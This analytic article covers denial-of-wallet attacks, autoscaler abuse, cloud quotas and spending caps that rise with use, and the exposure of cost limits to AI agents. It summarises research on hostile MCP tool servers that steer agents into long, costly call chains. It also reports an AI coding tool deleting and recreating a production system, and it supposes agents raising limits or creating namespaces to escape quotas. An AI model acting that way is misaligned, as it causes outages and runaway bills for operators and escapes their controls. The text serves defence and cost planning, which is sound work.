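A denial-of-service attack floods a website with requests until real customers can't get through. If the site runs on a fixed set of servers, the owner loses sales but pays no more for the servers. An autoscaler keeps the site up by adding machines, which the owner has to pay for. *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (Dorsett, Mann and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea of attacking a service through its bill to a 2008 blog post by Hoff, who called it economic denial of sustainability.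 The attack succeeds when the owner can no longer afford to run the service.

The term "denial of wallet" came into use with serverless platforms, where every fake request adds directly to the bill. *Denial of Wallet* (Kelly, Glavin and Barrett, 2021) defines it as the deliberate, continual triggering of serverless functions to exhaust the victim's money. It also notes that timeouts and request limits can turn the attack back into an ordinary outage.

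Rejected requests can still cost money. Dorsett and colleagues cite a software engineer's 2024 post reporting that requests rejected by an AWS storage bucket cost up to $1,300 a day.

### What a slow flood would cost

In 2021, Kelly and colleagues knew of no publicly recorded denial-of-wallet attack, and testing one on a commercial platform would have cost real money, so they built a small test bed from four desktop computers. One ran OpenFaaS, an open-source serverless platform, and a program that calculated what its activity would have cost at AWS, Google, Microsoft and IBM prices. The other three acted as attackers.

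In the first test, a single machine sent requests to one unprotected function for an hour and triggered it more than 130,000 times. The platform added copies of the function to keep up. Limiting requests from each address then contained the damage, and the researchers concluded that a short flood from one machine is a poor way to hurt a victim financially.

They also measured how the content of a request affects its running time. On AWS Lambda with 512 MB of memory, a function that makes thumbnails took 0.24 seconds for a 540-pixel-wide picture, about 3 seconds for one of 4,320 pixels and 9.9 seconds for one of 8,640. Lambda charges by running time, so the largest picture costs about 40 times as much to process as the smallest. A limit on upload size therefore caps the cost of each request, which a limit on the number of requests can't do.

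Their best-known figure is for an attack in which 1,000 hijacked computers each send the three-second function 2,000 requests an hour. The attack would cost the victim roughly $40,000 in a month and $400,000 to $500,000 in a year. Each computer sends about one request every two seconds, which a limit designed to catch floods could easily miss.

The $36,000 monthly figure is calculated by multiplying the network's roughly 1.46 billion requests a month by the cost of a thumbnail call, about 0.0025 cents at Lambda's list price. At that price, the 130,000 calls in the one-hour flood would have cost about $3.

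The estimate leaves out Lambda's concurrency limit. The network sends 556 requests a second, and at 2.95 seconds each they need a concurrency of about 1,640. An account with the default limit of 1,000 would refuse about four in ten requests, including some from customers, and the attack would cost about $22,000 a month. If the operator reserved a concurrency of 50 for the thumbnail function, the bill would be at most about $1,100 a month, but most customers would get no thumbnails during the attack.

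Kelly and colleagues also describe a less direct harm. A young company could mistake the fake users for growth, hire staff or borrow money as a result, and then see those users disappear overnight.

### Telling fake requests from real ones

Dorsett and colleagues found only ten peer-reviewed papers on denial of wallet that met their criteria. They sort the attacks into three types:

- A blast sends a huge number of requests in a short time. It is easy to notice, and rate limits work well against it.
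- A slow, steady stream stays within the normal range of traffic for weeks. Cost alerts can catch it, but people who receive many alerts start to ignore them.
- A chained attack triggers one function that starts several others, so a single request costs as much as many. It uses the same fan-out as an accidental loop, and its origin is hard to trace.

Researchers have built several detectors and report high accuracy. Gringotts monitors functions' processor use, memory and running time, and detects an attack in 1.86 seconds with more than 95.75 percent accuracy. DoWNet turns traffic records into heat maps and classifies them using an image-recognition network, with 97.98 percent accuracy. FODWNN-DoWAD, a 2025 system that also uses a neural network, has a reported accuracy of 99.05 percent.

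These scores probably overstate how well the detectors work. Companies rarely disclose attacks, so researchers rely heavily on synthetic traffic, which Dorsett and colleagues say can't fully reproduce the noise of real use. Even a detector with an accuracy of 99.05 percent would raise about 14 false alarms a day on a service that nobody was attacking, if it checked once a minute and made the same share of errors on normal traffic. An operator could tolerate that if each alarm sent a message, but probably not if each one blocked customers.

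Lavi, Brodt and colleagues (2024) came closer to real conditions in *Detection of Compromised Functions in a Serverless Cloud Environment*. They ran two open-source applications on AWS, simulated users and attacks, and trained a model on the logs that AWS already provides. It detected every attack, including denial of wallet, with a false alarm rate of 0.003. Because the model is designed to detect functions that behave abnormally after an attacker takes them over, it may miss a stream of ordinary-looking requests to a healthy function.

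Few companies seem to be looking for such attacks. Dorsett and colleagues surveyed security and network professionals in Australia. All knew about ordinary denial-of-service attacks, but only 13.6 percent had heard of denial of wallet, and none could say whether their organisation had been a victim. The percentages would fit a sample as small as 22 people, so they are a rough indication at best.

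### The yo-yo attack

A steady flood also costs the attacker, who has to supply the traffic. The yo-yo attack needs less traffic because it exploits the delay before an autoscaler removes capacity. Bremler-Barr and colleagues first described it in 2017 for groups of virtual machines. In *Kubernetes Autoscaling*, Ben David and Bremler-Barr (2021) tested whether Kubernetes was also vulnerable, since pods start and stop much faster than virtual machines.

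The test used a small web server on Google Kubernetes Engine, with 4 pods on 4 one-vCPU machines and an autoscaling target of 50 percent CPU use. The attack added 20 times the normal load for 10 minutes, paused for 20, and repeated. Each burst drove the service to as many as 120 pods and 32 machines. After the burst, the pods stayed for 5 minutes and the machines for another 10, so the owner paid for idle capacity during most of the pause.

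| | Constant flood | Yo-yo on Kubernetes | Yo-yo on virtual machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's average traffic (normal load = 1) | 20 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Economic damage, from extra machines | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Damage to response times | 0.75 | 1.15 | 1.66 |
| Economic damage per unit of attack traffic | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Damage is measured relative to the service's steady state. With a third of the traffic, the yo-yo attack caused about 70 percent of the economic damage, so each unit of traffic did more than twice as much harm. The 70 percent figure is close to what would be expected from the scaling delays. The extra machines take about three minutes to arrive and leave about 15 minutes after the burst, so they run for roughly three-quarters of each half-hour cycle.

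The yo-yo attack also slows the service at the start of every burst, whereas a constant flood slows it only once. Pods start faster than virtual machines, which reduced the slowdown, but the bill was much the same because the pods still needed machines to run on.

The experiment involved very little money. At the 5 cents per vCPU per hour assumed earlier, 32 machines cost $1.60 an hour. The ratio of damage to traffic is the result that carries over to larger services. It was measured on real machines in a real cloud, but with one simple application and without the rising and falling traffic of ordinary customers.

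### Detecting and blunting the bursts

Ben David and Bremler-Barr trained an XGBoost classifier to recognise the attack from response times, processor load and the numbers of pods and machines. They report 95 percent accuracy in the text and 94 percent in the results table. The classifier caught every attack in the test data, and about one in nine of its alarms was false. The data included only 21 attack samples, and about 30 percent of them, chosen at random, went into the test, so a single misjudged run would change the score by several points. The researchers had no data from production clusters and don't promise the same accuracy there.

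The classifier also needs at least three full cycles before it can classify the traffic. Cycles in the study lasted 21 to 36 minutes, so this means paying for one to two hours of the attack.

In the training data, the regular load ran continuously and the attack came in bursts, so a detector of this kind could well flag a harmless service whose load also comes in bursts. An agent that queues a large batch of work every half hour would produce much the same rise and fall in pods and machines, and a similar bill. An alarm might therefore still be useful, but blocking the traffic would stop the company's own work.

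Chamberlain, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Exploiting Kubernetes Autoscaling for Economic Denial of Sustainability* that the yo-yo attack's regular cycles make it easy to spot and that a serious attacker would use a less predictable pattern. They tested such a pattern on a Kubernetes cluster running a demonstration online shop. In each two-hour test, simulated customers used the shop throughout and the attacker joined in for the second hour. The strongest of three attacks sent four times as much traffic as the weakest. The results below are for customers who arrive in bursts and show the number of service units charged, where a unit is roughly one processor core or 4 GB of memory.

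| Billing method | No attack | Weakest attack | Middle attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use in each minute | 4.2 | 4.5 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| Highest use in the hour | 7 | 6 | 11 | 18 |
| Rolling average over an hour | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 5.7 |

Under per-minute billing, the strongest attack raised the charge to 2.6 times normal, but under the rolling average it raised the charge by only 28 percent. When customers arrived at random instead of in bursts, the per-minute charge rose only to 1.6 times normal. Stronger attacks tended to do less damage per unit of traffic. Single runs can be noisy; in one, the weakest attack appears to have lowered the hourly peak from 7 units to 6.

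Customers can rarely choose how a cloud provider bills them, but they can change how their autoscaler reacts. Chamberlain and colleagues configured the HPA to skip scaling decisions at random half the time. The charge fell by about 9 percent without an attack and by 7 percent under the weakest attack, and the cluster dropped almost no requests. Under the strongest attack, the charge was 1 percent higher than with the standard HPA. The researchers call this a proof of concept, and the saving seems too small for a main defence.

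Other projects try to stop hostile traffic from counting as load. *SPARK* (2026) combines KEDA with demand forecasts and a network filter, so that the cluster scales only for traffic classified as legitimate. *Automatic Adjustment of HPA Parameters and Attack Prevention in Kubernetes* (2026) uses random forests, a machine-learning method, to identify attacking addresses, and diverts their traffic to decoy pods. In its test, errors stopped rising once the decoys had taken over the attack traffic.

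These filters rely on hostile traffic looking different from legitimate traffic. A company's own runaway agent sends well-formed requests from a known address with valid credentials, so a filter would let them through and the cluster would scale to serve them. Only a limit on capacity or spending applies equally to an attacker and to an agent stuck in a loop.

### One request, many model calls

Ordinary web requests cost so little to serve that an attacker needs many of them to do harm. Requests to an agent cost more, and the cost varies much more widely because the agent may answer after one model call or make fifty, and each call may run a tool that starts further work. Someone who controls part of what the agent reads can influence how many calls it makes.

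Several studies examine hostile tool servers. Agents often connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) altered the text that MCP servers return so that the agent made a long series of wordy calls before it received its answer. They tested six language models on two standard sets of tool-use tasks.

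The agents usually still completed the task, so users would have little reason to complain. With one version of Meta's Llama, the success rate on the first set was 96.2 percent, against 98.1 percent with benign servers. The average output per query, however, rose 315-fold, from 260 tokens to 81,830. The largest increase was 658-fold, from 87 tokens to 57,255, and the smallest was about 65-fold. Energy use rose 100 to 560 times. Prompt filters and monitors of the agents' output seldom detected anything.

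Longer runs also raise concurrency, as the slow model call did in the order function. If the model generated 50 tokens a second, a typical Llama query would take 5 seconds with an unaltered server and 27 minutes with the altered one. At one query a second, the number of queries in progress would rise from about 5 to more than 1,600. The researchers limited each reply to 16,384 tokens, but this did not prevent the increase because the agent wrote many replies. They measured the token counts on real models running on their own GPUs, but they used a simulator rather than a production system.

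Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, studied what happens to a tool's answer after the agent has received it. Because agents resend their context with each call, the company pays for that answer again every time. If the starting prompt has P tokens, each tool result has T tokens and the agent makes N calls, the total input is

N × P + T × N × (N − 1) ÷ 2

With a prompt of 2,000 tokens and results of 5,000 tokens each, 20 calls send 990,000 tokens to the model and 40 calls send 3.98 million. At an assumed price of $3 per million tokens, the calls cost $2.97 and $11.94 respectively. Doubling the number of calls roughly quadruples the cost, whether or not the tools are hostile.

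In 243 runs across six model families, the total input of one session reached 14,293 times the input of its first call. This ratio is a poor guide to cost because the first call can be very short. The most expensive attacked session cost $3.40 at list prices, against at most $0.025 for a harmless one, a factor of 136. Among the earlier results that Zhang and colleagues also list, *Overthinking* found increases of up to 142 times in tokens, while *Clawdrain*, which used a real model service in a setup close to production, found only six to seven times. The attacks differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the smallest factor comes from one of the more realistic tests.

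An attacker needs less traffic when each request costs more. Running up $40,000 a month in the thumbnail example took about 1.46 billion requests. At $3.40 a session, fewer than 12,000 sessions would cost as much, or about 16 an hour, which is too few for any limit on request rates to catch. This comparison uses the worst session on record and assumes that the agent already relies on a hostile or compromised tool, which is much harder to arrange than sending web requests.

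### Limits on a session

Deleting old tool results cuts the repeated charges but often makes the agent fail. On 12 tasks that needed earlier results, agents succeeded in only 2 when the host (the program that runs the agent) deleted the history. When the host compressed the history instead, they succeeded in 10 with one model provider and 11 with another. Keeping the full history raised the average cost of a session by 21 to 36 percent.

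Zhang and colleagues therefore combine compression with four limits that the host checks before each model call: prompt size, context growth rate, number of repeated calls and total spent. In replays of 41 recorded attacks, each run under three settings, the limits contained every attack. Replays can't show how an attacker would adapt to the limits.

With a fixed spending limit of $0.10 per session, agents completed 13 of 24 ordinary test workflows. They completed 22 when the host let them spend more if they showed evidence of progress. The altered servers in Zhou and colleagues' experiments kept agents going by making each extra call look like a step towards the answer, so a host would need a sign of progress that the tool can't supply itself, such as a passing test or a finished file.

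## Quotas and spending limits that rise with use

A session limit works only if the team running the agent has set it, but a provider's quota applies to a whole account or project even if the team has set no limits. For example, the autoscalers for the 20 test copies of a service might each request 100 pods of half a core, or 2,000 pods in total. These pods need 134 machines with 8 vCPUs and room for 15 pods each, which cost about $54 an hour at 5 cents per vCPU-hour. With a project quota of 200 vCPUs, the cluster stops growing at 25 machines and 375 pods, which cost $10 an hour, although the autoscalers still request all 2,000 pods.

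The provider enforces the quota outside the cluster, so an agent that can edit every setting in Kubernetes still can't exceed it. This makes a quota a good last barrier if the workload can't raise it. However, AWS and Google Cloud now offer to raise many quotas automatically when use gets close to them. Google also raises the monthly spending cap on its Gemini models as a customer pays more.

### Automatic increases on AWS

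AWS (2025) launched automatic quota management on 7 October 2025 to warn customers who were about to run out of quota. On 25 November, AWS (2025) added automatic increases, at no charge and in all commercial Regions. Customers have to turn the feature on and choose one of two modes. AWS's *Service Quotas Automatic Management* lists what each one does:

| | Notify Only | Notify and Auto-Adjust |
|---|---|---|
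| Use passes 80 percent of the quota | sends a message | requests an increase, with no message |
| Use passes 95 percent | sends a message | requests an increase and sends a message |
| AWS turns down a request | does not apply | sends a message |

A customer in Auto-Adjust mode may therefore get no notification while a quota rises. Suppose a runaway workload uses 850 units of a quota of 1,000 and AWS raises the quota to 1,200. Usage is now 71 percent of the quota, too low to trigger the 95 percent notification, and AWS can raise the quota again without notice when usage reaches 960 units, or 80 percent of the new quota.

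AWS processes these automatic requests without a support case and doesn't guarantee approval. The criteria may be stricter than those its staff apply to manual requests, and AWS gives no detailed reason for a refusal. A customer can then submit a manual request, and AWS may grant the increase it refused automatically.

The feature has worked poorly in at least one independent test. Wittig (2026), in *How to Monitor and Auto Adjust AWS Service Quotas?*, created 50 interfaces in AppSync, an AWS service for building data interfaces, to reach its quota, but the quota didn't rise. He tested only one quota, two months after the launch, and AWS may have fixed the fault since. He also found that AWS takes one to three hours to detect that use is near a quota.

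That delay limits the damage from a fast runaway. A Lambda function can fill the account's default pool in ten seconds, but the pool would stay the same size for at least the first hour, so an engineer who responds within that hour can act before the quota rises. If the runaway starts on a Friday evening and nobody looks until Monday, AWS has time to raise the quota many times.

AWS can automatically increase only some quotas. For example, it monitors three DynamoDB quotas but doesn't adjust any DynamoDB quota automatically. The AWS guide doesn't name the supported quotas, but Wittig found a list in the AWS console under "View supported quotas". A company that relies on its Lambda concurrency limit as a cap, or on its processor quota for EC2, AWS's virtual machines, should check that list before turning on Auto-Adjust. Until then, it should assume that both can rise.

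AWS raises a new account's low Lambda concurrency limit without the customer choosing a mode, so that limit isn't a lasting cap either. Reserved concurrency is a safer cap, because a function with a reservation of 50 is still limited to 50 when the account's limit goes up. The increase goes to the shared pool.

### Google Cloud's quota adjuster

Google Cloud's equivalent, the quota adjuster, also has to be turned on. Google Cloud offers it only where past activity is enough to predict when more quota will be needed. The adjuster checks whether peak use has come close to a quota and, if so, requests an increase, typically of 10 to 20 percent. It never requests a decrease.

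The adjuster can raise many quotas, including those for virtual machines' processors, GPUs, disk space and IP addresses, and for the number of machines and managed instance groups. Running out of quota for processors, disk space or addresses would otherwise stop a runaway group of machines, because every new machine needs all three. The adjuster can also raise the limits on the total processor capacity that Cloud Run may use in a region and on requests per minute to Google's AI models on its Vertex AI platform.

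The adjuster doesn't change the limits on individual services. A Cloud Run service with a maximum of 10 instances stays at 10 even if the project's quota rises. The risk is greatest for projects where agents create new services, because each new service has its own maximum and the quota is the only limit on the total.

Once turned on, the adjuster applies to every supported quota in the project. If Google later supports another quota, the adjuster starts raising that one too, so a list that an operator checked months earlier may be out of date. An administrator can also turn on the adjuster for a whole organisation. Google's console doesn't offer the settings at that level, so a project team that checks only the console might not realise the adjuster is on.

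The adjuster makes no requests for a quota on which the customer has set a manual cap. Customers can also set up an alert for every adjustment, and the console can list the adjuster's past requests.

### How small increases add up

An increase of 10 percent sounds harmless, but each one builds on the last. To multiply a quota by m in steps of rate r takes

steps = ln(m) ÷ ln(1 + r), rounded up

| Quota grows to | Steps of 10 percent | Steps of 20 percent |
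|---|---|---|
| 2 times its size | 8 | 4 |
| 5 times | 17 | 9 |
| 10 times | 25 | 13 |
| 100 times | 49 | 26 |

In the example of the 20 test copies, the 200 vCPU quota covers 25 of the 134 machines they need. It covers all of them after 18 increases of 10 percent or 10 increases of 20 percent. GKE keeps retrying after a quota error, so the cluster soon uses each increase without anyone having to restart anything.

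How long this takes depends on the time between increases, which Google's documentation doesn't specify. If each increase is 10 percent and there is one a day, the two or three that fit in a weekend would raise the quota by at most a third. With one an hour, the quota would grow about 400-fold in the 63 hours from Friday evening to Monday morning, though Google would surely refuse further increases long before then.

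The total cost rises faster than the table might suggest, because the company pays for every day's usage. Suppose a workload uses all its quota, like the pods stuck in a busy loop, and the quota starts at 200 vCPU. If the quota stays fixed, the workload costs $240 a day, or $6,000 over 25 days. If the quota rises by 10 percent each day, the same 25 days cost about $23,600, and at 20 percent each day they cost about $113,000.

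The quota also stays high after the runaway has ended. Suppose a project normally uses 150 of its 200 vCPU, and a runaway lasts for eight increases of 10 percent, which raise the quota to about 429 vCPU. When an engineer fixes the fault, use falls back to 150 but the quota stays at 429, so the next runaway can grow to more than twice the original quota before it reaches a limit. Someone has to lower the quota by hand, which is easy to forget because nothing is broken.

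### A spending cap that rises with payments

The Gemini API, through which programs use Google's Gemini models, has a limit of this kind on money. Google places every paying account in a tier, and each tier has a monthly cap on what the account may spend on the API. Google's *Billing* gives these conditions:

| Tier | How an account qualifies | Monthly cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | links an active billing account | $250 |
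| 2 | has paid $100, and 3 days have passed since its first successful payment | $2,000 |
| 3 | has paid $1,000, and 30 days have passed since its first successful payment | $20,000 to $100,000 or more |

Google upgrades an account automatically, usually within ten minutes after it meets the conditions, and says it rarely refuses an upgrade. Payments for any Google Cloud product count, so a company that has spent $1,000 on virtual machines can qualify for a spending cap of at least $20,000 on AI models, even if it has never used one.

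Google announced this system in March 2026, with the tier caps due to take effect in April. In *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, Stephen and Babar (2026) said the automatic upgrades would give customers more capacity sooner, with lower spending requirements than before.

A runaway workload can meet the payment condition by itself. Google charges customers on its Postpay plan at the end of the month or as soon as their costs reach the tier's cap, and that charge is itself a payment. Google pauses the service at the cap until the next month, but if the payment qualifies the account for the next tier, that tier's cap applies instead.

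The worst case is easy to work out for an account that is two months old and has paid $50 in total. Google also limits how much many accounts can spend in any ten minutes, to $10 in Tier 1 and $200 in Tiers 2 and 3. Suppose an agent's loop starts at six on a Friday evening and spends as fast as these limits allow:

- By 10:10 p.m. the loop has spent $250 and reached the Tier 1 cap. Google charges the card, and ten minutes later the account is in Tier 2.
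- At about 11:50 p.m. it reaches $2,000. The next charge takes the total paid past $1,000, and around midnight the account enters Tier 3.
- At about 3 p.m. on Saturday it reaches $20,000, the lowest Tier 3 cap.

This assumes that every charge goes through at once and that Google approves both upgrades. If the cap had stayed at $250, the run would have ended on Friday night after spending one-eightieth as much. An account without the ten-minute limits, which Google applies according to billing history, could reach the same total much sooner.

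### The Davies case

In April 2026, a cap rose in this way for Jesse Davies, an AI consultant in Australia. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* is based largely on his own LinkedIn post. According to index.vn, he had built more than 120 applications with Google AI Studio, Google's tool for building with its models. He gave each project its own API key (a code that identifies the caller for billing) and used separate billing accounts and two-factor authentication. He had set a budget alert at A$10, about US$7.

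Months earlier he had published an application from AI Studio as a Cloud Run service and then forgotten about it. The service had a public web address, but he had not shared it and no search engine listed it. An attacker found the address anyway and did not need to steal the API key, because it was stored in the service and Google's proxy added it to every incoming request.

The attacker sent about 60,000 requests overnight, some of them to an image model. When Davies saw the budget alert the next morning, Google had already charged A$10,000 and his card was out of funds. Google charged another A$15,000 while he was talking to its support staff. The bill reached A$25,672.86 (about US$18,392), more than 2,500 times the budget he had set.

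His account was in Tier 2 when the attack began. The attack pushed its spending past the $1,000 that Tier 3 requires, and Google moved it up without telling him, which raised the cap to at least $20,000. The account must already have been more than 30 days past its first payment, which is the other condition for Tier 3.

Tom's Hardware gives the Tier 2 cap as $2,000 in its article but $1,400 in the headline. The article converts the bill at about 72 US cents to the Australian dollar. At that rate A$2,000 is about US$1,430, so the headline figure probably comes from treating the $2,000 as Australian dollars. Google's table lists $2,000 for Tier 2, and Google prices the API in US dollars, so the cap was most likely US$2,000. The final bill was about nine times that, or about 13 times $1,400.

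A limit on Cloud Run instances would not have helped here. If the attack lasted eight hours, the service received about two requests a second. At Cloud Run's default of 80 concurrent requests per instance, a single instance could have forwarded them all if each took less than about 38 seconds. The cost came from the model calls, which averaged roughly 31 US cents each, and the only automatic limit on them in his account was the cap that rose.

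Davies counted nine Google Cloud safety features that could have prevented the incident but were off by default. One that already existed was a per-project spending cap, which Stephen and Babar had announced in the same March post as the new tiers. The cap stays at the amount the customer set even when the account changes tier, and it takes effect after a delay of about ten minutes.

He needed several days to reach a person at Google who could help. Google eventually waived the bill, though a company can't plan on a waiver. Mein-MMO's *He went to sleep normally* reports that he wrote on Reddit that he also got back the A$9,800 Google had taken over five payment attempts.

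*Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar* (Johnson, 2026) describes Rod Danan, whose company used Google Maps and had never paid more than $50 a month. In March an outsider used his key to generate videos and images, and Google charged his card $10,138 within minutes. Google at first refused a refund, then paid him back after the article appeared. In *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, a post on Google's developer forum, a member of a family that runs a tyre shop in Brazil reports a $14,000 bill and says billing thresholds rose during the abuse.

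A bug can produce the same pattern without an attacker. In *Unexpected Billing due to Infinite Loop Code in Google AI Studio Build*, a user reports asking an AI agent in AI Studio to build a web application and running the code exactly as written. A loop around a Gemini call never met its stopping condition, and the user got a bill for the calls. As with most of these reports, the customer's account is the only evidence. The tier rules don't distinguish between payments for a bug, an attack and a successful product.

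### What Google has changed since

Google still expands spending limits automatically, and after Johnson's article it said it would not change this policy. Its changes give customers more ways to set their own limits.

By August 2026 Google was moving existing Gemini customers to prepayment, which means buying credit in advance. It had required this of many new customers since late March. When the balance reaches zero, every key on the billing account stops working, though delays in Google's processing can let some use through. Prepayment therefore keeps a customer who has bought $100 of credit from running up an $18,000 bill.

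However, Google recommends that customers switch on auto-reload, which buys more credit whenever the balance runs low. In Google's example, auto-reload adds $100 each time the balance falls below $30. At those settings, a loop that spends $1,200 an hour would trigger 12 purchases an hour until the account reached its tier cap, and the successful payments may help to raise that cap. An optional monthly limit on automatic purchases stops this, but without it the customer has much the same exposure as before.

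In July 2026, *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026) announced a preview of spending caps on Google Cloud's budgets, which until then had only sent alerts. These caps cover more than the Gemini API. When a service in a project reaches its monthly cap, Google pauses further use of it without deleting anything. In the preview, the pause lasted until someone lifted it by hand.

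The caps became generally available in November, with automatic monthly resets, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026). If the reset restores the service while the fault remains, the loop can spend the full cap again each month. Customers also pay for any use beyond the cap that occurs before Google enforces it.

The caps apply only to the Gemini API, Google's Agent Platform, Cloud Run and Cloud Run functions, not to virtual machines or databases. Milkie Way's loop spent at least $29 on database reads for every dollar on Cloud Run. A $100 cap on Cloud Run would still have ended the loop, because the reads came from there, but they would already have cost about $2,900 even if Google had enforced the cap instantly. Holding the total to $100 would have required a Cloud Run cap under $4.

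Google is also moving accounts to threshold billing, in which a provider typically charges a customer each time the unpaid total reaches a set sum. Lane (2026), in *Google Cloud Is Moving Accounts To Threshold Billing*, reports receiving an e-mail in November about his account's move. The change gives a runaway workload less time to run up charges unnoticed. Payments could also count towards the Gemini tiers sooner.

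### Adjustable or fixed

The argument for adjustable quotas is that fixed ones cause outages. AWS says automatic adjustment lets customers grow without unexpected interruptions or constant monitoring of quotas across many accounts and Regions. Some customers want no cap at all. Donald, in *Why "[Billing Update] Gemini API usage tier updates and billing caps*, wrote on Google's forum that the new tier caps made no sense and asked why Google couldn't simply let customers pay. For a company whose product depends on the Gemini API, a pause until the first of next month could cost far more than a surprise bill.

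Automatic increases work well for gradual growth. If a shop's traffic grows by 5 percent a month and its quota has 25 percent to spare, the quota runs out in the fifth month. After that, an increase of 10 percent about every two months is enough. A person could request those increases, but in a company with hundreds of projects someone will eventually forget one.

Automatic increases do little for sudden surges, which are more likely to cause an outage. If a sale triples a shop's traffic within an hour, the quota has to grow by 12 steps of 10 percent or 7 steps of 20 percent, and AWS needs at least an hour to detect that the first step is due. The shop has to request a larger quota before the sale, even if it has turned on automatic increases.

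Automatic quota adjustment helps most when use grows slowly, which makes it a weak cap on runaway use that also grows slowly. It detects that use is close to the quota, but not whether that use comes from customers, an agent's forgotten test or an attacker who stays just below the alert thresholds.

Both providers can refuse an increase, but they base that decision on what they can supply or are willing to risk, not on the customer's budget. Google, for instance, may refuse one because it can't raise a quota beyond a certain value in one region. A company that wants to stop at $500 a day therefore can't expect the provider to refuse at that point.

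A stronger defence is that the quota adjusters are optional. A company that wants fixed quotas on AWS or Google Cloud can keep most of them fixed by leaving the feature off, although any agent with the right permission could still request an increase. The Gemini tiers and the Lambda limit of new AWS accounts rise without anyone opting in, so customers need a separate limit there that doesn't depend on use, such as a project spending cap or reserved concurrency.

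Within a project, an operator can leave Google's adjuster on for quotas such as log writes or requests to an encryption service, where reaching the limit breaks things and an increase costs little, and put manual caps on processors, GPUs and Cloud Run capacity. A manual cap turns the adjuster off for that quota instead of setting a ceiling for automatic increases, so someone has to review the capped quotas as the business grows.

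Running agents' tests in a separate project makes that review easier. An outage in a test project rarely affects customers, so its quotas can stay fixed and low. The production project can keep automatic increases, and a forgotten loop in the test project no longer uses up production's quota.

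## Agents that can create scaled resources or edit their limits

A low quota protects a test project only if the agents working there can't raise the quota. Agents that deploy software often have permission to change its limits too, and an agent without that permission may still be able to create another service with its own limit. If one agent raises a service's maxReplicas from 100 to 1,000 and another creates ten services with a maximum of 100 each, both changes allow 1,000 replicas, but a reviewer who looks for changed limits will find only the first.

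### Permissions that come with deploying

Cloud providers define a separate permission for each kind of action and group permissions into roles or policies, which an administrator grants to a person or program. The roles or policies that suit a developer or a deployment tool usually include permission to change limits.

| Limit | Permission that changes it | Common bundle that includes it |
|---|---|---|
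| maxReplicas on a Kubernetes HPA | update or patch on horizontalpodautoscalers | the built-in "edit" role |
| Reserved concurrency on a Lambda function | lambda:PutFunctionConcurrency and lambda:DeleteFunctionConcurrency | AWSLambda_FullAccess |
| Maximum size of an AWS Auto Scaling group | autoscaling:UpdateAutoScalingGroup | PowerUserAccess |
| Maximum instances of a Cloud Run service | run.services.update | Cloud Run Developer |
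| Maximum size of a Google managed instance group | compute.autoscalers.update | Compute Instance Admin |
| AWS quota | servicequotas:RequestServiceQuotaIncrease | PowerUserAccess |
| Google Cloud quota | cloudquotas.quotas.update | Cloud Quotas Administrator |

On Cloud Run, permissions alone can't stop an agent that can deploy new code from also raising the maximum number of instances, because that limit is part of the service's configuration.

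Lambda has separate permissions for code and concurrency, but deployment tools often need both. In CloudFormation, which creates AWS resources from text files called templates, reserved concurrency is one line in the function's description. A tool that deploys templates with that line needs permission to set and remove the reservation.

Agents also tend to inherit the permissions of the person who set them up. AWS instructs developers to connect a coding agent to its CloudFormation tools by entering the name of a local profile, a set of credentials stored on the developer's computer. The tools then act with that profile's permissions. AWS lists writing templates, checking them and troubleshooting failures as typical tasks. Read access should be enough for these, so a developer can create a restricted profile for the agent instead of using their own.

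AWS itself has had trouble with inherited permissions. In December 2025, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, change a customer-facing system. Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment, causing a 13-hour interruption, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which draws on a Financial Times report. AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

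Amazon blames misconfigured access controls, not AI. It says the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that the same thing could happen with any developer tool. The incident affected only one service, in one of two Regions in mainland China. In both versions, the tool could do more than its task required, so the disagreement makes little difference to anyone setting limits. Amazon later required peer review for access to production systems.

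A stolen key can cause the same kind of damage. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* describes a three-person agency whose AWS bill was normally $10 to $15 a month. The agency had experimented with a chatbot on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models. Attackers stole the agency's access keys from a virtual machine and ran up $14,000 in charges in a day.

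The chatbot was designed to use Haiku, a small model, and the agency expected to spend less than $100. But the keys allowed full access to Bedrock, and in 2025 AWS had removed the setting customers used to turn on individual models, so all of them were available. Restricting the keys to Haiku would have lowered the price of each stolen call but would not have limited the number of calls.

### A cap on each object

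An agent that can't edit existing limits can still raise the total that can be requested by creating more objects, as in the earlier example of the 20 test copies. If ten services can each scale to 100 replicas, at half a core per replica, together they can request up to 500 cores. Adding an eleventh service with the same settings raises that to 550, while every service stays within its maximum.

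A limit on the total has to be set on whatever contains all the scaled resources, but an agent may be able to get around that limit by creating another container of the same kind.

| What the agent creates | Cap on each one | Limit on the total | How the agent could get a fresh limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes workloads | maxReplicas | resource quota on the namespace | create another namespace |
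| AWS Auto Scaling groups | maximum size | the account's vCPU quota in the Region | use another Region |
| Lambda functions | reserved concurrency | the account's concurrency limit in the Region | use another Region |
| Cloud Run services | maximum instances | the project's processor quota in the region | use another region or project |

A namespace is a named division of a Kubernetes cluster, often one per team. A new namespace has no resource quota until someone adds one, so an agent that can create namespaces can escape an existing quota on its own.

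CloudFormation calls the set of resources it creates from a template a stack. Customers can create several stacks from one template, for example to run identical test and production systems. The resource names don't collide because AWS builds each one from the stack's name and the resource's name in the template.

The sample template in AWS's *Create a scaled and load-balanced application* creates an Auto Scaling group, a load balancer and the network rules between them. If a company sets the group's maximum to 10 machines and an agent creates a stack for each of 12 test versions, the 12 groups can grow to 120 machines in total. The company also pays for 12 load balancers, even when the groups are at their smallest.

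### The DN42 scan

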